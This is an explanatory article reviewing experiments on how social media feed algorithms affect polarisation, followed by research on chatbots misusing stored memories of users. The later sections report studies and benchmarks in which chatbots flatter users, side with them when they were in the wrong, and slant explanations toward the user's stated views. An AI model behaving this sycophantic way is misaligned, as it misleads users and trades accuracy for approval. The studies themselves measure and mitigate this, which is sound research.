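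In another simulation, *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023), readers repeatedly received recommendations drawn from 40,000 news articles, and their reading became politically polarised over time. Calibration slowed this polarisation. Calibration usually means keeping the mix of recommendations close to the mix of what a person has already read, so that someone whose past reading is 60% from one side doesn't end up with recommendations that are 95% from that side.

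Simulations can cover long periods with few resources, but their results depend on how the simulated people behave. The simulated users in Chaney's study could pick only from the recommendations. Real people also search, take advice from friends and get bored, all of which could weaken the feedback loop.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The largest experiments on political beliefs took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics designed them with researchers at Meta, which supplied the data but could not block publication.

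Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) began *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* by measuring how common filter bubbles were among all American adults on Facebook. Meta's software gave each user a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and scored pages and groups by their audiences. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Politics made up 6.9% of what the median user saw, so much of the like-minded content was probably about subjects such as families and hobbies.

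The experiment involved 23,377 volunteers. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook placed posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half. The table shows how this changed what they saw.

| Source of content | Ordinary feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

More than half of the posts that replaced like-minded ones came from sources that leaned neither way. People with the altered feed also saw slightly less uncivil content, and less from sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation. They became more likely to click on or respond to the like-minded posts that remained, which suggests that demand for such posts does not come only from the algorithm.

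Nyhan and colleagues then compared the two groups on eight measures of political attitudes, including extremity, belief in false claims, and affective polarisation (the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one). They found no measurable effect on any measure and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move the median person past about 5% of other people. The estimates for seven of the eight measures were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations.

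In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) made a more drastic change on both platforms. For three months, they replaced the personalised feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. The experiments had more than 20,000 participants on each platform. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that the researchers recruited people through invitations at the top of their feeds, and expected the chronological feed to reduce political participation.

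People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and politically mixed sources, as critics of algorithms would hope. But they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, with the latter rising by over two-thirds on Facebook. Their political knowledge and participation did not change significantly, nor did any form of polarisation.

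A third experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, this cut the share of political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. Although their feeds were more trustworthy, people ended up knowing less about the news, and they were no less polarised.

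Critics later objected that Meta had used emergency ranking measures around the election to limit misinformation. The comparison feed therefore limited misinformation more than Facebook's usual one, which could explain some of the rise in untrustworthy content when Guess and colleagues took users off it. The researchers replied that they had already warned in their paper that results might differ at another time or with another algorithm. That is a fair defence, but this caveat limits what anyone can conclude from the paper. If Facebook's usual algorithm polarises people more than the emergency version did, an experiment in those months could have missed the effect.

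### Whether YouTube leads people to extremes

Critics of YouTube have made a stronger claim than Pariser's, that its recommendations lead people "down a rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether recommendations are more partisan than what people choose to watch, using bots (automated accounts) and viewing histories from 2021 and 2022.

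For each of 125 real users, four bots watched the same 60 videos from the user's history, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed recommendations. One always took the top suggestion beside the video, one picked at random from those suggestions, and one picked at random from the homepage.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that copied the real user. The gap was greatest for users who had watched the most far-right content. It did not change as the bots watched more videos, which is evidence against the idea that recommendations lead viewers to increasingly partisan videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right suggestions beside the video almost disappeared within about 30 videos, although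 they lasted longer on the homepage.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences. Their method can't fully separate those preferences from the algorithm's influence, because the real users had seen YouTube's recommendations for years, and these may have helped form the preferences that the first bot copied. The study also began two years after YouTube made major changes to its algorithm, so critics' earlier warnings may have been right at the time.

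Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested beliefs directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments on a site that looked like YouTube and used real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, people watched a starting video and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. The balanced version offered two videos that took the same side as the one just watched, and the slanted version offered three.

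The slanted version changed what people watched. Compared with the balanced version, it raised the share of liberal videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points. The slanted version had a much smaller effect on opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the effect was statistically significant for only two groups, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved by 0.05. The larger shift is the same as one person in five moving up one step on every five-point question.

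The starting video had a clearer effect. Among moderates given slanted recommendations, those who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one, which shows that the survey could detect persuasion. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme series had no additional effect.

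In these experiments, a session of slanted videos, lasting 23 minutes on average, did little to change people's minds about two familiar issues. The recommendations came from YouTube's own network but did not depend on the participant's viewing history, so the experiments tested slanted recommendations, not a user model. Liu and colleagues also note that their samples could not detect an effect limited to a small group of susceptible people. On a platform with billions of users, such a group could still be very large.

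### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reported an effect after only a week. The experiment changed how prominently X showed hostile political posts but kept the same mix of left-wing and right-wing sources. It did not need X's cooperation, because participants installed a browser extension that rearranged the feed before it appeared on screen.

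The study had 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, and took place during the 2024 election campaign. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile, and such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the treatment. After three days with their ordinary feeds, some participants had hostile posts moved far down for a week, while others had extra ones inserted that matched their own politics. Each treatment had its own control group.

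Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in the United States, though it is only about two points on a 100-point scale, and the margin of error for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06. The evidence is stronger than either result alone because the two treatments had opposite effects of similar size. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any change in their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

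People also felt less angry and sad while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment ended, too soon to show whether the warmer feelings lasted. The time people spent on X and how often they reposted did not change significantly. If larger studies confirm this, a platform could reduce hostility without losing much business.

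### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, investigated why switching off an algorithm had so little effect on Facebook. Their experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and included 4,965 active American users of X. At the start, 76% used the personalised feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it, so some people switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

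| Share of users at the end | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed with algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
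| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations across all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off changed almost nothing. After seven weeks, the people who had switched it on held views much like those of people who had used it all along. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

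The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed them more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. People who switched it on were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would have stayed in their feeds even if they had gone back to the chronological version. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that switching the algorithm on increased conservative accounts' share of posts in a person's chronological feed by 9 percentage points, or 60%. People who switched the algorithm off had often chosen accounts to follow while using it, so it still had some influence on what they saw.

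Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who don't. They were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. The researchers adjusted for such differences and got the same result, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. The result for switching the algorithmic feed on also comes from only about 1,200 people.

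These findings show that a feed can influence beliefs, but they don't support Pariser's account of how. Conservative content made up 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' personalised feeds and 5.4% in their chronological ones, whereas a filter bubble would have shown them less of it. For Republicans and independents, the share was also slightly higher in the personalised feed, at 54.2% compared with 52.4%. The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, who were probably more receptive to such posts. However, X's algorithm did show both sides more posts from activists who agreed with them, which is closer to what Pariser described.

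The conservative tilt predates Elon Musk's purchase of X, then called Twitter. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts that the company had kept on a chronological feed. In six of seven countries, the personalised feed amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

### Why the results differ

The differences in results seem to depend much more on what the researchers changed than on how long the experiments lasted. The Facebook experiments lasted three months and found no effect, while Piccardi and colleagues found one on X after a week. Facebook's altered feed showed people about one fewer uncivil post a day. The extension used on X removed about nine in ten of the roughly 17 hostile political posts that participants had been seeing each day.

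The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. About half of the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, compared with about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw in 2020. An algorithm has more opportunity to influence political views when more of the posts it ranks are political. X's owner can change the algorithm at any time, so a second experiment on X might give a different result.

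Results also depend on which outcomes a study measures. Party loyalty is a stable part of many people's identity, while views on a new criminal investigation or a foreign leader are easier to change. Gauthier and colleagues found effects only on the more changeable kind of view, and the Facebook experiments mostly measured more settled attitudes. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) found a similar contrast on a smaller scale. After a week with either a personalised or a chronological feed on X, people's exposure to news and their behaviour had changed more than their opinions of the platform and its news.

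The headlines overstate some of the disagreement. Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out effects of up to about 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the shift on X. However, their experiment could have detected a much smaller change in feelings towards the other party. The best reading is that reducing hostile content may make people slightly less hostile, but reducing like-minded content in general does not.

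The most important difference between experiments for interpreting the Facebook results is whether they increase or reduce exposure to the content or algorithm being tested. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content, and they warn that increasing it might have a larger effect. If switching an algorithm on changes people but switching it off does not reverse the change, an experiment that only switches it off will show no effect, even if the algorithm has already had a large influence.

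### Effects that build up over years

No experiment lasting weeks can show what a feed does over ten years, because the long-term effect depends on how quickly each week's effect fades. Suppose a feed moves opinions by 0.005 standard deviations a week. If nothing fades, the total after 13 weeks is 0.065, too small for Nyhan and colleagues to rule out with confidence. After five years it is 1.3, enough to move a person from the median to about the 90th percentile. But if half of the accumulated effect fades every week, the total never exceeds 0.01. A three-month experiment could easily fail to distinguish between these two cases.

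Some evidence suggests that the effects of Facebook's feed do not build up much over time. Nyhan and colleagues found that the effect of their altered feed did not depend on how long people had been on the platform. This evidence is indirect, because people who joined in different years differ in other ways, and even the newest users had formed habits before the experiment began.

Experiments that change individuals' feeds also miss effects on everyone else. If a platform rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and people in both the treatment and control groups will see those posts. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) examined the whole debate instead of individual attitudes. It estimates that a chronological feed would make a political debate less segregated, because people would spread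 their attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow. That could happen without any change in the attitudes that Gauthier and colleagues measured.

A platform could detect a gradual effect by assigning new users to different feeds on the day they join and surveying them for years. Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments and experiments on new users. Twitter's control group shows that a company can run such a comparison at very large scale, but the researchers used it to measure which politicians and news sources gained a larger audience, and did not ask users what they believed.

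## Chatbots that lean too heavily on what they remember

A feed can only choose among existing posts, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so anything it has stored about the user can affect the content of the answer. This can go wrong in three ways.

Irrelevant personalisation means bringing up a remembered fact that has nothing to do with the question. In one test, a user asked what GDP measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 defined it correctly, then compared it to crime statistics because the user was a retired police officer. Another user asked what "liquidity" means in finance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered condolences for a grandparent's death because the user had mentioned an inheritance.

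Preference narrowing means offering only what matches the user's past preferences. Suppose someone who has mentioned running and a tight budget asks how to meet people in a new city. If the chatbot suggests only free running clubs, the user won't hear about choirs or volunteering, which might have suited them better.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. If a user says they support rent control and later asks how it affects housing supply, a sycophantic answer plays down the evidence against it.

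### Measuring the three failures

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the GDP and liquidity examples in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They tested 13 models with user profiles that listed ten traits, such as age, job, health and emotional state. Some profiles were invented and others were taken from Reddit. Each model answered questions with no user data, with only a profile, with only memories of earlier conversations, and with both.

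To measure irrelevance, the researchers used questions whose correct answer is the same for everyone. Another language model marked each answer from 1 (full of irrelevant personal details) to 5 (none), and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0% to 100%. They scored sycophancy similarly, with a model judging how far each personalised answer had shifted towards the user's preferences.

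For narrowing, they combined 50 profiles with 100 requests for advice. They collected every option that appeared in any answer to a request, typically about 20, and marked which ones would be useful to each person. The score is the share of these that an answer included:

useful-item recall = useful options in the answer / all options useful to that person

An answer that offers four of ten useful options scores 40%. The table shows the average scores of the 13 models.

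| Resistance to | No user data | Profile and memories | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personalisation | 100% | 54% | 45.9 |
| Preference narrowing | 81% | 40% | 41.7 |
| Sycophancy | 87% | 25% | 61.7 |

Irrelevance scores varied widely between models. When given both a user profile and memories, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6%. The profile caused most of the decline in scores, and with memories alone every model scored at least 84%.

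The narrowing score is the hardest to interpret because it counts every missing option as a loss, and a user may prefer four well-chosen suggestions to ten. People's ratings of how useful the answers were did not fall in line with the scores. Six people checked a sample of the automatic judgements and agreed with 84% to 90% of them, but they assessed the judge's score and reasoning instead of marking the answers independently, which makes agreement more likely.

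### Asking the model to check first

As a simple remedy, Wang and colleagues had five of the models consider whether a question called for the profile and memories before answering it. The average irrelevance score rose from 53% to 91%, but the narrowing score rose only from 35% to 43% and the sycophancy score only from 12% to 40%. Without user data, the same models had averaged about 81% on both narrowing and sycophancy.

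The difference makes sense because a model can easily leave out a remark about police work, but it is much harder to notice that a list omits a choir or that an explanation is one-sided. The researchers conclude that a profile changes the range of answers a model selects from, even when the answer doesn't mention the profile.

### PersistBench and OP-Bench

Two other benchmarks from 2026 tested memory more closely. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a list of four to 16 remembered facts along with each question. In 200 cases, the model might bring facts from an unrelated part of the user's life into the answer. In another 200, a remembered belief or trait might bias the answer. In the last 100, the model needed the remembered facts to answer well.

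The median model failed 53% of the irrelevance cases and 98% of the sycophancy cases. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 4% and 59%. Failures are probably much rarer in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for the cases most likely to cause them. They also counted a case as failed if any of three replies was bad, so the median failure rate for a single reply in the irrelevance cases would be between 18% and 53%.

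The last 100 cases test whether a model uses remembered facts when it needs them, because a model could pass the first two tests by ignoring its memory. GPT-4o failed 13% of the irrelevance cases but 53% of the cases where it needed the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% and 2% respectively, so a model can use its memory when needed and still usually ignore it when it is irrelevant. However, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 87.5% of the sycophancy cases.

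Filtering the memories involves a similar trade-off. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, irrelevance failures fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use necessary facts rose from 20% to 97%. Having a language model choose the memories had smaller effects. Irrelevance failures fell from 50% to 31% and failures to use necessary facts rose from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, probably because a user's opinion on the subject of a question looks relevant to it.

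*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems that search a store of memories and pass the results to a chatbot. Its 1,700 test cases covered repetition, in which a chatbot works the same few facts into its answers to different questions, but not narrowing. Adding memory lowered models' overall scores by 26% to 61%.

More elaborate memory systems tended to do worse on OP-Bench. With GPT-4o-mini, a system called MEMOS scored 42%, compared with 56% for simple retrieval and 83% for no memory. Yet MEMOS correctly answered 78% of questions about past conversations, compared with 49% for simple retrieval. A company that chose a memory system by how well it recalled past conversations could therefore make its chatbot more irritating.

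The systems returned memories even when the question had nothing to do with any of them. The models then gave those memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention here means the weights a model assigns to different parts of its input. By contrast, the set-up in Wang and colleagues' irrelevance test first decided whether a question needed any memories, which may explain why memories alone did so little harm there.

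### Agreeing with users and mirroring their views

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied sycophancy using real people's chat histories. Thirty-eight students in the United States used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers distinguish agreement sycophancy, where a model is too quick to approve of the user, from perspective sycophancy, where it explains a subject from the user's point of view without necessarily endorsing it.

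To test how readily models agree with users, the researchers gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The accounts came from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that the writer was wrong. The models answered with no conversation history, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile drawn from that history.

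| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

A short profile had a larger effect on three models than the conversations it summarised, probably because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Some of the effect doesn't depend on knowing the user. Adding unrelated, artificial conversations of the same length raised the rate by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The results for GPT 5.1 suggest that memory doesn't always make a model more agreeable, though that model already sided with the user in 41% of cases.

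To test mirroring, Jain and colleagues had two of the models explain a possible government policy on each of ten political topics. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views, on a four-point scale. Adding a student's history made no significant difference on average. But ratings were higher when the model could infer the student's politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing, by about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

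The effect is much stronger when a profile states the preference outright. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. So a memory that records "User supports rent control" may slant an answer more than a long history from which the model would have to infer that view.

### Searching by conversation

Using a chatbot can also change which questions people ask. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, with either a web search engine or a chatbot built on GPT-4. Both drew on the same balanced collection of articles. The researchers measured how one-sided people's queries were:

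confirmatory querying = share of queries that favour the person's existing view − share that go against it

Someone with three queries in favour and one against scores 75% − 25% = 50%. The average score was 1.5% with web search and 15% to 16% with the chatbot. People made only three or four queries each, so the gap is about half a query per person.

A second experiment set the chatbot to share each person's view, oppose it or stay neutral. Confirmatory querying averaged 42.9% when the chatbot agreed with people, 15.6% when it was neutral and 12.3% when it disagreed. Opposing people's views did not significantly broaden their search. The chatbot had no memory of its users, but one that mirrored their known opinions could also increase confirmatory querying.

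Chat can narrow a search even when the topic isn't political and the system has no user model. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people looked for live events. Those who could only chat took longer and were less satisfied than those who had ordinary filters, because a blank chat box doesn't show what is available. They either found the kinds of event they already had in mind or learned that the catalogue didn't include them. Offering chat alongside the filters had almost no downside.

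### Real conversations and human judges

Many tests of personalisation use invented users and have language models mark the answers. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) compared this approach with human data. They collected 550 conversations between 50 real users and chatbots, and hired people to judge three steps: inferring lasting traits from a conversation, choosing the traits that matter for a new question, and writing the personalised answer.

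For the first step, the annotators made 5,949 judgements about inferred traits. They found an additional 22% of traits problematic when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. The most common mistake was to treat a single request as a lasting trait, for example by inferring from one translation that the user was learning French. In another case, a model assumed that the user had the five years of marketing experience described in a fictional cover letter. Synthetic conversations contain fewer misleading cues like these, so tests that use them make the task look easier than it is.

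The annotators thought that about 20% of a user's traits were relevant to a new question, while the models selected 40% to 60%. The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with people, so using one model to check another's choices would miss much of the problem.

Even when the models received only traits that the annotators considered relevant, 54.6% of the personalised answers were no better than generic ones. On a five-point scale where 3 meant no preference, answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged slightly above 3, and those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 averaged below 3. Language models rated the same answers higher than people did. This casts some doubt on Kaneko and colleagues' finding that memory made their chatbots much more helpful, because Claude did the rating.

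Current personalisation therefore seems to improve a typical answer only slightly. This finding may underestimate its value to users, because "no better" includes ties and the annotators were judging on behalf of strangers. Someone with a nut allergy might greatly value a recipe that avoids nuts, while an annotator might hardly notice. Memory is also likely to help more when a user returns to a long project than when they ask an isolated question. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 20 people who used ChatGPT for software tasks disagreed about whether personalisation helped, but they tended to prefer memory about the project to memory about themselves.

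Some of the errors are easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgements to flag doubtful traits, then had the original model revise them. In a test on 250 traits, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

### Effects on beliefs and choices

There is strong evidence that memory changes what chatbots write, but much less evidence that this changes what people believe or do. In the first experiment by Sharma and colleagues, people who used the neutral chatbot asked more one-sided questions than people who used web search, but their essays were no more one-sided and their stated opinions did not shift. They did favour an article on their own side more strongly afterwards. Among people who used the chatbot that shared their views, opinions hardened by 0.27 points on a six-point scale, but the difference from the neutral chatbot narrowly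 missed statistical significance.

The largest experiment on personalisation itself, run at Google DeepMind, found few effects. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots. One remembered earlier sessions, one had a profile based on a long survey, and one had no personal information. Participants talked to their chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

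People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them rate the chatbot as more useful or competent. All three groups came to feel closer to their chatbot over time, but personalisation did not increase that closeness. It also did not make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones, and five days may be too short for some effects to appear.

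Memory may have made people more open. The number of personal details they revealed grew faster with the chatbot that had memory, although they did not report disclosing more. This fits the loop that Kaneko and colleagues found, in which an assistant mentions a remembered fact and the user adds to it in response. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than those in the group without personalisation. But the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have caused this reluctance.

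The trial did not measure narrowing or sycophancy. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict. They also cite a study of political persuasion in which tailoring arguments to a person's demographics or opinions made only a small difference compared with changing the model or its rhetorical strategy. An agreeable chatbot may therefore affect how users treat the people around them more than how they vote.

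After five days of advice from a chatbot, participants in the trial's memory group and the group without personalisation felt less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than before. The survey group showed no such decline. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a chatbot drawing on survey answers seems more like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation seems more like a friend and so a more plausible substitute for one.
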